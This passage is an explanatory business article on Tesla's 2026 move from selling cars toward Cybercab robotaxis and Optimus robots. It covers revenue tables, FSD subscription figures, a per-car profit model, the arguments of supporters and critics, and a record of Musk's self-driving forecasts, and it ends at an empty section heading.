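# Tesla's 2026 shift to robotaxis after the loss of the US electric-car tax credit

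## What Tesla sold, and what it announced in April 2026

Tesla, based in Austin, Texas, makes electric cars and large batteries. In 2026, under chief executive Elon Musk, it began moving much of its investment and some of its factory space to driverless taxis and humanoid robots, neither of which yet earned it significant revenue. The move followed two years of falling car sales and the end of the EV tax credit, a US federal credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of new electric cars. In April 2026, Tesla started building the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, and raised its planned investment for the year to more than $25 billion.

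### How Tesla earns its money

Tesla took in $94.8 billion in 2025, about $2.9 billion less than in 2024. Its profit fell from roughly $7.1 billion to $3.8 billion. The breakdown below comes from Tesla's *Form 10-K*, the annual report the company files with the US securities regulator.

| Source of revenue | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales, including driving software | 72.48 | 65.82 | −9% |
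| Regulatory credits | 2.76 | 1.99 | −28% |
| Car leasing | 1.83 | 1.71 | −6% |
| Services and other | 10.53 | 12.53 | +19% |
| Energy generation and storage | 10.09 | 12.77 | +27% |
| Total | 97.69 | 94.83 | −3% |

Car sales still brought in more than two-thirds of Tesla's revenue. The company delivered about 1.64 million cars to customers in 2025. The industry treats deliveries as a stand-in for sales, partly because Tesla publishes the number a few weeks before its accounts. Almost 97% of the year's deliveries were the Model 3 sedan or the Model Y, a compact sport utility vehicle, according to Jalopnik's *End Of An Era*. Deliveries fell for the second year in a row, and the Chinese carmaker BYD, which sold more than 2.25 million battery-powered cars, replaced Tesla as the world's largest seller of them, according to Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slumped 46% last year* (2026). The causes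 of the decline are disputed. One possible cause is the loss of the EV tax credit. Congress repealed it in July 2025, American buyers rushed to use it over the summer, and electric-car sales dropped once it expired at the end of September.

Regulatory credits go to the carmaker, unlike the EV tax credit, which went to the car's buyer. A company that builds only electric cars does better than emissions and fuel-economy rules require, earns credits for the surplus, and can sell them to rivals that would otherwise pay fines. Tesla books no separate production cost against this income, so nearly all of the $1.99 billion from 2025 counted towards profit before tax. That is a large sum for a company that earned $3.8 billion after tax, and it is at risk because the law that repealed the EV tax credit also restricted some of the programmes that generate regulatory credits.

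The energy business sells solar equipment and batteries, from the Powerwall for homes to the Megapack for electricity companies. It made up 13% of revenue in 2025 but 22% of gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold). Services, which cover used cars, repairs, paid charging, insurance and parts, brought in almost as much revenue as energy but less gross profit, because their gross margin was only about 7%.

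Tesla's driving software, FSD (Supervised), which it sells as Full Self-Driving, steers the car but needs an attentive human driver, who remains responsible throughout. Tesla includes income from the software in car sales and doesn't report it separately. It publishes only a count of users, which was 1.1 million at the end of 2025. Tesla calls these "active FSD subscriptions", but about 70% were owners who had paid once, upfront, according to the summary of Tesla's January results call in climateerinvest's *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That leaves about 330,000 people paying monthly. Tesla began withdrawing the upfront option in early 2026, replacing a large payment on the day of sale with smaller recurring ones.

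### Robotaxi and Cybercab

Robotaxi, with a capital letter, is Tesla's ride-hailing service. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with a small group of Model Ys, each carrying a human monitor, and Tesla later added a service in the San Francisco Bay Area with a safety driver at the wheel. A car counts as driverless only when it runs with neither a safety driver nor a monitor on board, which Tesla calls "unsupervised". Musk had projected that the service would reach half of the American population by the end of 2025, but at that point it consisted of pilot programmes in two states. In January 2026, Musk told investors that Tesla was giving some paid rides in Austin with no safety driver, on a "randomly selected" basis (quoted in Mathews, 2026, *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI*).

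Tesla presented the Cybercab as a prototype in October 2024. Unlike in the Model Y taxis, nobody inside can take over the driving. According to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026), passengers get a touchscreen and a stop button, which makes the car pull over when it is safe and connects them to a support line. Public rides began in Austin on 3 September 2026. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that by 19 November the car was also running in Dallas, while Tesla's other robotaxi cities still had only Model Ys.

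On the eve of the September launch, Tesla had 420 registered vehicles in Texas, 45 of them Cybercabs. Registration means that the state has authorised a car for driverless operation, but a registered car may not be carrying riders. Tesla did not disclose how many Cybercabs were.

A car without pedals also raises the legal question of whether it meets federal safety standards. Under US self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a new model meets those standards and can sell it without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks compliance afterwards. Tesla notes in its annual report that some of the standards do not yet account for vehicles designed to drive themselves. On the day of the Austin launch, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the situation.

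### April 2026

On 2 April Tesla (2026) reported that it had built 408,386 cars in the first quarter and delivered 358,023. Deliveries were 6% higher than a year earlier, when Tesla was facing a backlash over Musk's role in the Trump administration, but analysts had expected about 370,000. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, who is usually enthusiastic about the company, called it an "underwhelming start" to the year, according to Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up*. Tesla had built about 50,000 more cars than it delivered, and its stock of unsold cars grew from 15 days' supply at the end of December to 27 at the end of March. Battery storage fell to 8.8 gigawatt-hours from 10.4 a year earlier.

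On Saturday 18 April, Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston. It posted maps of the two service areas and videos of Model Ys driving with nobody in the front seats, but gave no fleet size (*Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston*, Business Recorder, 2026). These were the first new cities where Tesla skipped the supervised phase, according to Alvarez's *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators* (2026). One early rider paid $6.15 for a 2.25-mile trip.

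Robotaxi Tracker, a group that monitors the industry, counted just two cars in Houston, serving about 24 square miles of suburbs well outside the centre. In Austin, ten months after the launch there, only about a dozen of more than 40 cars were driverless. Joann Muller, Axios' transportation correspondent, reported both counts in *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) and pointed out that Tesla was due to report its results four days later. The launch showed that Tesla was prepared to send cars with nobody in the front seats into a new city from the first day, but not that it could do so in large numbers.

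Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), released on 22 April, reported quarterly revenue of $22.4 billion, up 16% from a year earlier, and profit of $477 million, up 17%. FSD (Supervised) had 1.28 million paid users. Paid Robotaxi miles had nearly doubled since the previous quarter. These include every mile driven with a paying rider, with or without a safety driver in the car. Every Bay Area car had a safety driver, so the figure is a poor measure of driverless miles, meaning those driven with nobody supervising in the car. Tesla said it was preparing to serve Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas next.

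*FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces at length the conference call that followed. On the call, Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, raised the 2026 forecast for capital expenditure, which is spending on factories, machines, computers and other lasting assets. Tesla had spent $8.5 billion in 2025, and Taneja raised the 2026 forecast from the more than $20 billion given in January to more than $25 billion. He warned that free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, would be negative for the rest of the year. He also said that Tesla would now sell its cars by presenting FSD as the product and the vehicle as "only the delivery mechanism".

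Musk said on the same call that Tesla had "just started production of Cybercab" and that output would be very slow at first and speed up towards the end of the year. Asked about new models, he said that "probably most of our production long-term will be Cybercab", because most driving involves only one or two people. In January he had already said he expected Tesla to make far more Cybercabs than all its other vehicles combined.

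Tesla's written report made a narrower forecast than Musk's on the call, which covered Tesla's output as a whole. Under the heading "Robotaxi", the report said that the Cybercab would begin to replace the existing Model Ys and become the largest-volume vehicle "in the fleet", meaning the taxis in Tesla's service. Axios read the sentence more broadly, as a sign that Tesla might sideline the Model Y, its best-selling car, much as it had the models it was already retiring.

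Musk also said driverless service would reach "a dozen or so states" by the end of 2026. Driverless software might reach customers' own cars in the fourth quarter, he said, though he called that a guess. He expected that Robotaxi income would probably not be material before 2027. Even then, outsiders may find that income hard to see, because Taneja counts the Robotaxi business within services and other revenue, alongside used cars and repairs.

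The last April news was a 38-second video that Musk posted with the caption "Cybercab has started production". The news agency AFP had reported it by 24 April, in a story Malay Mail published as *Musk says Tesla has started 'robotaxi' production* (2026). It is unclear exactly when production began. Tesla had published a photograph in February of what it called the first Cybercab off the line in Texas, and its report of 22 April listed the car as in "pilot production", the stage at which a manufacturer builds small numbers to try out a new line. Volume production was to follow later in the year. Musk's post did not include the number of cars Tesla had built.

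### The end of the Model S and Model X

Tesla was closing a production line in California as it opened one in Texas. Musk had announced in January that the Model S, a large sedan, and the Model X, a large sport utility vehicle, would get an "honorable discharge" because the company was moving to a future based on autonomy. At about the same time, Tesla replaced its mission of speeding the world's transition to sustainable energy with that of building "a world of amazing abundance".

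The last Model S and Model X cars left the Fremont factory on Saturday 9 May, after 14 and 11 years respectively, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). Tesla marked the occasion with a "Signature Series" for invited buyers, and Musk had said in January that ending the two programmes was "slightly sad" (Gizmodo, 2026). Tesla had sold roughly 750,000 cars across the two models and has announced no replacements (Quartz, 2026).

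The loss was mostly symbolic. The Model S established Tesla's reputation and was the first car the company built at Fremont, but by 2025 the two models and the Cybertruck pickup together accounted for about 51,000 deliveries, or 3% of the total. The closure left Tesla with three consumer cars, the Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck. In April, Fremont still had capacity to build more than 550,000 Model 3s and Model Ys a year.

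Tesla will use the freed space to build Optimus, a general-purpose humanoid robot it is still developing. Workers had started dismantling the old line before the last cars were finished, beginning with the areas that made smaller parts and leaving final assembly until May. Musk expected the robot line to start in late July or August and said that a four-month changeover would be "insanely fast". Tesla has designed the line with capacity for a million robots a year, but Musk declined to predict how many it would produce in 2026, saying only that the start would be quite slow.

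Supporters and critics of the shift disagree about how much of the fall in Tesla's car sales came from the loss of the tax credit. They disagree about how quickly the driverless service can grow beside Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and whether Tesla's cars are safe enough for that expansion. They also disagree about whether a two-seater can make up most of Tesla's production, what Optimus is worth, and whether the company can afford to pursue both.

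## Why Tesla and its supporters expect robotaxis to earn more than cars

A carmaker earns most of its profit on a car when the car is sold, and the buyer may not buy another for years. Tesla's management argues that a self-driving car would earn money on every trip for as long as it lasted, and that Tesla can build and run such cars more cheaply than its rivals. In October 2026 management told investors to expect Robotaxi to contribute significantly to revenue and profit in 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Tesla Inc Earnings*, a summary of that month's results call. Musk thought the effect might become noticeable in the second quarter and grow later in the year.

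### The case for owning the taxi

In ordinary ride-hailing, much of each fare goes to a driver, who usually supplies the car. A company with a driverless car keeps the whole fare but has to pay for the car. Tesla says that employing no driver and making its own vehicles give it a cost advantage over ride-hailing companies. In July, a Bank of America analyst asked whether Tesla would also offer its taxis through other companies' apps to keep them busier. Musk said he expected to keep the whole business in-house because "the economics will be so compelling" that demand would exceed what Tesla could supply, according to the transcript published by AllMind. Demand on that scale would probably require fares well below those of today's taxis, so Tesla's case depends heavily on low costs.

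The most concrete reason to expect higher earnings is the low cost of Tesla's hardware. Waymo and most other developers combine cameras with radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras and a computer of its own design, and it already fits both to the cars it sells, so a Model Y taxi needs few extra parts. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, told investors in July that Tesla had shown "safe, comfortable, and affordable autonomy with just cameras". The company's evidence was 380,000 driverless miles, which is a small sample for judging safety, but Tesla saves money on sensors whatever its safety record turns out to be.

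Musk said in April that AI4, the computer in current cars, should be able to drive far more safely than a person. Its successor, AI5, would therefore go first to robots and data centres, and Tesla could delay paying for a new computer for its cars. Other hardware may raise costs. In July Musk said the Cybercab would have a Starlink satellite connection, since a taxi could otherwise get stranded where mobile coverage is poor.

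Tesla's customers also supply driving data. In April Elluswamy said they would pass 10 billion miles on FSD within weeks. Dangerous situations are often rare, and a large fleet encounters more of them than a few hundred test cars would. Tesla also employs test drivers across the United States. On the call that Alvarez transcribed, Elluswamy explained that when one of them takes over from the software, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. A rival without a large customer fleet must pay for most of its test miles, whereas many of Tesla's drivers pay Tesla for the software.

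This advantage doesn't fully apply to the Cybercab. Musk acknowledged in July that Tesla had to collect data specific to the new chassis before putting many of the cars on the road, and that it was using Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels and pedals to do so.

Tesla also expects one software system to serve many cities. The Cybercab and the Model Y run the same software, and Elluswamy said each new city had taken relatively little effort. He expected launch time to "trend towards zero", until Tesla could open whole states at once. If he is right, Tesla can spread its largest engineering cost over every car it runs, and later cities will cost much less to open than the first.

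An analyst from Wells Fargo asked why Tesla was adding cities with only dozens of cars in service when it could fill one or two cities first. Elluswamy replied that Tesla wanted to prove the system was general. The number of cities is therefore useful evidence about the software, but limited evidence about whether a busy fleet can make money. Lars Moravy, who heads vehicle engineering, said Tesla also goes city by city because local transport rules differ and there is no federal framework to replace them. Tesla will still have to work through those local rules even if its software improves.

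Finally, Tesla already has the factories. In October it listed annual capacity for more than 2.2 million Model 3s and Model Ys and more than 125,000 Cybercabs, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology company Tencent. A taxi operator without a factory has to buy its cars and pay the maker's margin. Tesla can move Model Ys from its sales stock to its taxi fleet, and it told investors in April that it would be making such "allocation decisions". But management said in October that production was the main limit on deliveries, so a Model Y that becomes a taxi may be one that Tesla could have sold.

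### Who makes the case, and what they stand to gain

Musk is Tesla's largest individual shareholder, and the pay award that shareholders approved in 2025 gives him a further interest in robotaxis. Its targets include 10 million FSD subscriptions and one million robotaxis in commercial service. The award also determines how Tesla counts subscriptions and deliveries. In its first-quarter report, Tesla explained that "active FSD subscriptions" include upfront purchases because the award defines them that way, and that its all-time deliveries include driverless taxis put into commercial service.

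Several of the best-known outside supporters also have money or business at stake:

- ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's fund manager, has long held Tesla among its largest positions. In a 2024 model it attributed nearly 90% of Tesla's value in 2029 to robotaxis.
- Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush argued in 2025 that AI and autonomy could be worth $1 trillion to Tesla. An AI fund that carries his name included Tesla when it opened that year.
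- Gene Munster is managing partner of Deepwater Asset Management, which invests in technology companies. He has backed Tesla's work on autonomy for years, though not everything it makes: in October 2026 he described its new Roadster sports car as engineering showmanship, according to 苏.
- Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research, which sells its analysis to investors, has concentrated on how many drivers already pay for FSD.

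Their forecasts may still be right, but ARK and Ives made theirs before Tesla had carried a paying rider in a Cybercab, and Ferragu's argument is about software that still needs a driver.

### Selling the software with a car attached

Until driverless taxis bring in significant revenue, FSD (Supervised) is the part of the case that investors can check. Tesla now centres its sales pitch on the software. Musk said in July that many customers were buying "Full Self-Driving with a car attached" and that people came into American stores asking for the software, whatever car it came in.

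Tesla (2026) reported that the number of FSD users rose from 1.28 million in March to 1.48 million in June and 1.74 million by the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier. In North America, FSD was active in about 55% of the cars delivered in the second quarter and more than 75% of those delivered in the third. In Europe, a newer market, nine European Union countries had approved the software by October, and more than 100,000 people were using it.

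The total still includes people who paid upfront, and Taneja, the finance chief, said in July that only 45% of users were paying by subscription. That is about 670,000 people, roughly double the number at the end of 2025. If each paid $99 a month, the American price when Tesla began withdrawing the upfront option, they would bring in about $0.8 billion a year. The business is valuable because an extra subscriber costs Tesla very little, but that income would be less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue.

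Ferragu gave the most optimistic reading of the numbers on the April call. Tesla had added 180,000 paying users in a quarter when, by his estimate, it sold about 100,000 cars in North America, so existing owners must have been signing up too. He suggested that most North American drivers with the newer AI4 computer might already be using FSD. Taneja told him he was "thinking about it the right way" and added that fewer subscribers were leaving, but gave no rate.

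The estimate shows strong demand, but it also implies that Tesla has fewer owners left to sign up in its best market. Further growth would have to come from new cars, new countries or higher prices. The share of new cars delivered with FSD active does not measure how many buyers are still paying a year later.

Tesla may return some of its subscription income to customers through insurance discounts. In six American states, new policyholders receive a perfect safety score for every mile they drive on FSD. Tesla says the discount can sometimes exceed the subscription fee. For those customers the software is effectively free, and Tesla gains only if they have fewer accidents, buy a car they otherwise wouldn't have, or remain customers long enough for their cars to become taxis.

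### What one robotaxi might earn

A simple formula gives the annual profit from one car:

**Annual profit = (total miles × paid share × fare per mile) − (total miles × running cost per mile) − fixed costs**

The paid share is the proportion of miles driven with a paying rider. A taxi also drives unpaid miles to pick-ups, chargers and depots, and these still cost money. Running costs include electricity, tyres and maintenance. Fixed costs here cover the car's loss of value, insurance, cleaning, depot space and the staff who help cars remotely.

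Suppose a robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year and riders pay $1.20 a mile for 60% of them. Its fares come to $43,200. Running costs are $0.25 a mile, or $15,000, and fixed costs are $20,000, so the profit is $8,200. If riders pay for only 45% of the miles, fares fall to $32,400 while costs stay the same, and the car loses $2,600.

All five inputs are assumptions because Tesla does not report them separately in its results. The table shows how far each could worsen before the profit disappeared, and how much the profit would fall if it worsened by 10%.

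| Assumed input | Illustration | Break-even value | Profit lost if 10% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total miles a year | 60,000 | 42,600 | $2,820 |
| Paid share | 60% | 49% | $4,320 |
| Fare per paid mile | $1.20 | $0.97 | $4,320 |
| Running cost per mile | $0.25 | $0.39 | $1,500 |
| Fixed costs a year | $20,000 | $28,200 | $2,000 |

Annual profit depends most on the fare and the paid share, and a 10% shortfall in either removes more than half of it. A company can often raise the paid share by lowering the fare. But if Tesla cut the fare to $0.90 and the paid share rose to 70% as a result, annual profit would still drop to $2,800.

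There is only a little evidence to replace these assumptions. One early Texas rider paid a fare in April that works out to about $2.73 a mile, and at that rate the car in the illustration would earn $63,400 a year. But a single short trip is a poor guide to the average fare, and a service with a handful of cars can charge more than one with 100,000 cars could.

Elluswamy said Tesla's taxis drive "basically continuously", compared with perhaps two hours a day for a private car. The assumed 60,000 miles a year is 164 miles a day, or about 11 hours of driving at an average of 15 miles an hour. That seems achievable for a reliable car in a busy city, but it is much less certain that riders would be on board for enough of those hours.

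Tesla's third-quarter accounts also give a rough cost for the car, about $34,400 in direct costs per delivery, compared with about $42,000 in car revenue excluding regulatory credits. A taxi that cost $34,400 and lasted five years would lose around $6,900 of value a year, about a third of the assumed fixed costs. A cheaper Cybercab would reduce that loss, but the other $13,100 depends on the cost of insurance and depots, and on how many cars one remote worker can look after.

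Tesla has a much more ambitious target of $0.30 per paid mile. Management said in October that it could see a path to that figure as the service grew and the cars spent more time in use. AlphaSense does not specify whether the target refers to cost or fare, although management's emphasis on keeping the cars in use suggests cost. The car in the illustration costs $35,000 a year to run over 36,000 paid miles, or $0.97 per paid mile. Cutting that cost to $0.30 while still charging $1.20 would raise the car's annual profit to $32,400. If $0.30 were the fare and costs did not change, the car would lose $24,200 a year. Tesla's case therefore depends on costs falling much faster than fares.

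### Compared with selling the car

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* that Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter. Car revenue was $20.56 billion, including $113 million of regulatory credits, and the gross margin without credits was 18.1%. These figures give a gross profit of about $7,600 per car delivered.

This slightly overstates what Tesla earned on each new car, because car revenue also includes leasing and the monthly fees of people who bought their cars earlier. At $99 a month, the 670,000 subscribers Tesla had in June would pay about $200 million a quarter, much of it for older cars. That is roughly $400 for each car delivered in the quarter.

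A robotaxi would earn Tesla $8,200 a year, or $41,000 over five years, compared with a one-time $7,600 from selling the car. This difference is the core of the supporters' case, and the arithmetic works on these assumptions. The taxi wouldn't have to be particularly busy to beat a sale. Matching $7,600 over five years requires $1,520 a year, which the car would earn with a paid share of just under 51%. It would break even at about 49%, so if the other assumptions hold, about two percentage points separate a taxi that loses money from one that earns more than a sale.

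The fairest comparison is with a car sold to someone who subscribes to FSD, as most North American buyers now do. Five years of payments at $99 a month add about $5,900, bringing the total to around $13,500. A taxi would match that with a paid share of about 52%.

A sale also has the advantage of recovering the cost of building the car almost at once, whereas a taxi recovers it over years of fares. If Tesla's capital costs 8% a year, tying up an average of half the car's $34,400 cost would reduce annual profit by another $1,400. Selling the car also passes to the buyer the risk that it wears out early or that something better replaces it, which Tesla would bear if it ran the car as a taxi.

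Neither profit figure includes Tesla's spending on research. Tesla must pay to develop driverless software no matter how few taxis it runs, and a profit of $8,200 on each of 1,000 cars would contribute only $8.2 million toward that spending. Supporters expect Tesla to earn that profit on each of hundreds of thousands of cars. Without that scale, the taxis would do little for Tesla even if each one paid for itself.

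### Tesla's cars and its customers' cars

Tesla plans to run a mixed fleet. Musk said in October that Tesla would own and operate the great majority of Cybercabs, while the Model 3, Model Y and Roadster would mainly be for people who want their own car. At the time, every Cybercab leaving the Texas factory went into Tesla's own fleet. Moravy hoped to begin delivering some to customers by the end of 2026, a small number at first, so that Tesla could learn how to support them.

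Elluswamy expected owners of other models to start adding their cars to the service around the second quarter of 2027, once Tesla had connected the cars to its fleet-management system and to the software that keeps taxis inside approved areas. An owner could then send out a car that would otherwise sit parked, and Tesla would take part of the fare.

Using customers' cars as taxis appeals to Tesla because it keeps its profit from selling the car and adds a commission, without tying up its own capital. Suppose a customer's car drives 20,000 extra miles a year as a taxi, again with 60% of them paid, at a fare of $1.20 a mile. It would bring in $14,400. An assumed 30% commission would give Tesla $4,320. After $5,000 in running costs, the owner would have $5,080 left before extra insurance, cleaning and wear.

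This works only for people who would have bought the car anyway. With the costs in the earlier illustration, someone who bought one purely as a business would make $8,200 before commission, so Tesla could take no more than 19% of the fares before that owner lost money. Private cars may also be least available when riders most want them, because many owners need their own cars at rush hour.

Fewer cars could join than Musk once suggested. In October 2025 he told investors that millions of Teslas on the road could "with a software update become full self-driving cars", according to CapEdge's *Tesla, Inc. Q3 2025 Earnings Transcript*. Six months later he said that cars with the older Hardware 3 computer could not drive unsupervised, because that computer has only an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. They would need a new computer and new cameras, and Tesla would have to set up small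 factories in large cities to do the work efficiently. It was also offering owners discounts if they traded in their cars for newer ones.

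## Why critics doubt the plan

Tesla's critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Some think Tesla's main business, making cars, has weakened and that promises of robotaxis and robots distract investors from this. Others expect robotaxis to make money but doubt that Tesla can deliver them on time or catch up with Waymo. The first group regrets that Tesla passed up other car models, which the second group may not mind if the robotaxis arrive.

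### A carmaker with a weaker core

Tesla's profits support the gloomier view better than its sales do. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after production and running costs but before interest and tax, was 16.8% in 2022. It fell to 9.2% in 2023, 7.2% in 2024 and 4.6% in 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s First Ever Annual Revenue Drop Is Not The Concerning Part*. In 2025, revenue fell only 3%, but operating income fell 38%.

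Deliveries recovered in 2026, but profit did not keep up. Jadeja (2026), in *Tesla's Profit Fell 43% and the Stock Held Up. Here's Why*, described the third-quarter fall in profit as one of Tesla's worst in years. The car business shrank in the same quarter, although adjusted earnings per share beat analysts' forecasts, according to the German market report *Tesla: Quartalszahlen überzeugen den Markt nicht* (2026). Regulatory credits, nearly all of which count as profit, brought in almost $400 million less than in an average quarter of 2025.

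Tesla's profit fell partly because it spent money on the shift itself. Its operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, rose 23% in 2025, or about $2.4 billion, while operating income fell by about $2.7 billion. Tesla attributed the extra spending partly to AI projects. The 2025 decline therefore reflects heavy spending on something new as much as lower earnings from cars. Higher spending explains less of the decline in earlier years. Nearly ten of the twelve percentage points of margin that Tesla lost after 2022 were gone by the end of 2024, before spending jumped.

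GLJ Research, which sells analysis to investors, holds the most extreme version of this view. On 22 October 2026 it repeated its advice to sell Tesla shares and kept its target price, its estimate of what a share is worth, at $24.86. Bannon (2026) reported in *Glj Research Reaffirms “Sell” Rating for Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA)* that this was 94% below the market price. An estimate that low can include very little value from robotaxis.

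Critics in the press have focused on the gap between what Tesla promises and what it sells. Sirois (2026) argued in *Tesla Wants to Be Seen as an AI Company* that Tesla's income statement did not match the AI future its managers were pitching. A week before the Cybercab's September launch, Fred Lambert of the electric-car site Electrek wrote that Tesla was presenting a car it had already unveiled in 2024 because it had "virtually killed all its other vehicle programs" (Lambert, 2026, *My Tesla Cybercab launch predictions*).

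In June 2026 only seven of the 54 analysts who covered Tesla still advised selling its stock, according to Claims Journal's *JP Morgan Upgrades Tesla to 'Neutral', Sees Robotics Driving Long-Term Growth* (2026). JPMorgan, for years one of the best-known sceptics, had just moved from sell to neutral and raised its target price from $145 to $475. BNP Paribas Exane also moved to neutral in October and raised its target from $266 to $420, according to Wallace's *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Upgraded at BNP Paribas Exane* (2026).

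These upgrades are weaker evidence for Tesla than they look. JPMorgan's came a month after a new analyst, Rajat Gupta, took over the stock, so it reflects a different person's judgement, not necessarily a sceptic's change of mind. Gupta's reasoning was also partly about other investors, who he said were looking past the slowing car business to what might follow it. An analyst can accept that a share price depends on robotaxis without being sure that they will come.

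The claim that Tesla is using robotaxis to distract investors from its car business is harder to support than the claim that the car business is weak. Tesla's large promises may not be meant to hide its falling profits, and it is spending billions of dollars on the new businesses, much more than it would cost just to change the subject. But even if Musk believes everything he says about the taxis, investors could still be paying too little attention to the cars.

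### Robotaxis that come late, or second

Tesla's low-cost hardware, large factories and customer data would help it expand quickly once its software is ready. If software is holding the service back, Tesla earns nothing from those advantages in the meantime, and Waymo can use the time to win riders and the trust of regulators. Tesla was not short of cars in April 2026, when it could build more than a million a year and was running about a dozen driverless ones in Austin.

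In a July note to clients, Barclays analysts wrote that the supposed strength of Tesla's approach was its "ability to scale more rapidly", but that many investors had come to see the rollout as somewhat slow. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) quoted the note alongside Paul Miller of the research firm Forrester, who pointed out that Waymo's cars had driven much farther. Barclays has since become more hopeful. It raised its target price considerably in October, citing a turning point for robotaxis, according to the German report *Tesla im Fokus* (2026). It also cited merger plans, which have no bearing on whether Tesla's taxis are catching up.

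Citizens, which began covering Tesla in July, expected revenue from both robotaxis and Optimus to fall short of Wall Street's forecasts (Prior, 2026, *Citizens Initiates Tesla*). Both products could still succeed, but investors who have paid for rapid growth can lose money even if the business grows well.

JPMorgan now doubts the plan's timing. Gupta admires how much of its hardware and software Tesla makes itself, and expects revenue to rise from about $95 billion in 2025 to roughly $203 billion in 2030, with nearly half of the increase coming from services and newer businesses. But he expects earnings to improve greatly only after 2028, whereas Tesla's management has told investors to expect a significant contribution from Robotaxi in 2027. He also warned in June that regulatory approval, proof of safety and the difficulty of expanding new technology could hold Tesla back. By early December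 he thought the robotaxi rollout was speeding up, but he kept his neutral rating and $430 target, according to the German agency notice *JPMORGAN stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'* (2026).

### Musk's forecasts before 2026

Both groups of critics rely on Musk's record. He has been forecasting self-driving cars since at least 2013, and the table lists some of the forecasts that Tesla's supporters and critics cite most.

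| Date | What Musk forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy in about three years | Tesla's software still needed a driver in 2018 |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none, and opened its service in June 2025 |
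| January 2021 | Cars that drive themselves more reliably than a person by the end of the year | FSD still needed an attentive driver |
| October 2024 | Driverless cars in Texas and California in 2025, and Cybercab production probably in 2026 | Some driverless rides in Texas by January 2026, safety drivers still in every Bay Area taxi that April, and Cybercab production in 2026 |
| January 2025 | A paid "unsupervised" service in Austin in June | The service opened on 22 June with a Tesla employee in each car |
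| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving themselves in the second half of 2026 | Tesla had 420 registered vehicles in Texas at the start of September 2026 |
| July 2025 | Ride-hailing for probably half the US population by the end of the year | Pilot programmes in two states |
| September 2025 | No safety drivers by the end of the year | Tesla was giving some paid rides without one in January 2026 |

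From 2015 to 2023, Musk repeatedly predicted that full autonomy was between a few months and three years away. Because the predicted date kept moving back, these forecasts give almost no information about how close the goal is. His forecasts of scale were even further off, by factors of hundreds or thousands.

Musk's forecasts were much more accurate for events a few months away that Tesla controlled. The Austin service opened in the month he had named. He also said that a car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by 28 June 2025, and a Model Y made the roughly 15-mile trip with nobody on board. But Tesla met the Austin date by dropping the hardest part of the promise, that the service would be "unsupervised". Checking a new forecast therefore means looking at what the cars are doing on the day as well as whether Tesla met the date.

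Investors also sued in February 2023, alleging that Musk had committed securities fraud by making misleading statements about when Tesla's cars would drive themselves. In September 2024 a judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism, and dismissed the case, but left the investors free to try again. The puffery defence is awkward for a company whose value depends so heavily on what its chief executive expects.

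### What a missed date shows

Critics sometimes argue that because Musk was wrong about 2020, robotaxis will never happen. That is a much bigger claim, and a simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much weaker the evidence for it is.

Suppose that in 2019 someone gave Tesla's reliance on cameras a 50% chance of ever producing a driverless taxi. Tesla was certain to miss its 2020 date if the approach could not work, and perhaps 90% likely to miss it even if the approach could, because the date was so ambitious. The miss therefore lowers the estimate only from 50% to 47%. Eight such misses would lower it to 30% if each were independent evidence, but they were not, because the same optimism produced them all.

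Tesla began giving rides without a safety driver in January 2026, which shows that its approach can drive a taxi in at least some conditions. The rides are far better evidence on that point than the missed dates. They are much weaker evidence that Tesla can run 100,000 such cars safely and cheaply, and Musk's failed forecasts of scale are a good reason to wait for evidence on that.

Delay alone would make the plan less valuable to investors. If capital costs 8% a year, a profit that arrives five years late is worth about a third less today. Tesla would also have to pay its engineers during those five years, and a rival might establish itself first. Musk's record is strong evidence for critics who doubt Tesla's timing, but fairly weak evidence that robotaxis will never matter to the company.

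Tesla replies in part that Musk's forecasts came with conditions. He described reaching half the population as a goal that depended on regulators. He admitted in October 2024 that he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames", and before the Austin launch he said Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety, so the date could shift". The safety argument is a good one, because a company should delay a launch if its cars aren't ready, but it would have been better not to announce a date.

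Tesla's other reply is that local rules slow it down. That fits poorly with Musk's claim before the Austin launch that Tesla's technology was "a general solution that works anywhere", which he contrasted with Waymo's city-by-city approach. Lambert also considers regulation thin in Texas and Florida, where Tesla has concentrated its expansion. Local rules may explain why Tesla hasn't entered a particular city, but they don't adequately explain why its fleet is small in a city where it already operates.

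Before the September launch, even Lambert, one of Tesla's harshest critics, expected the Cybercab to join the service in Austin, Dallas and Houston, and almost certainly in Florida. By 19 November it was running only in Austin and Dallas.

### The cheaper car Tesla set aside

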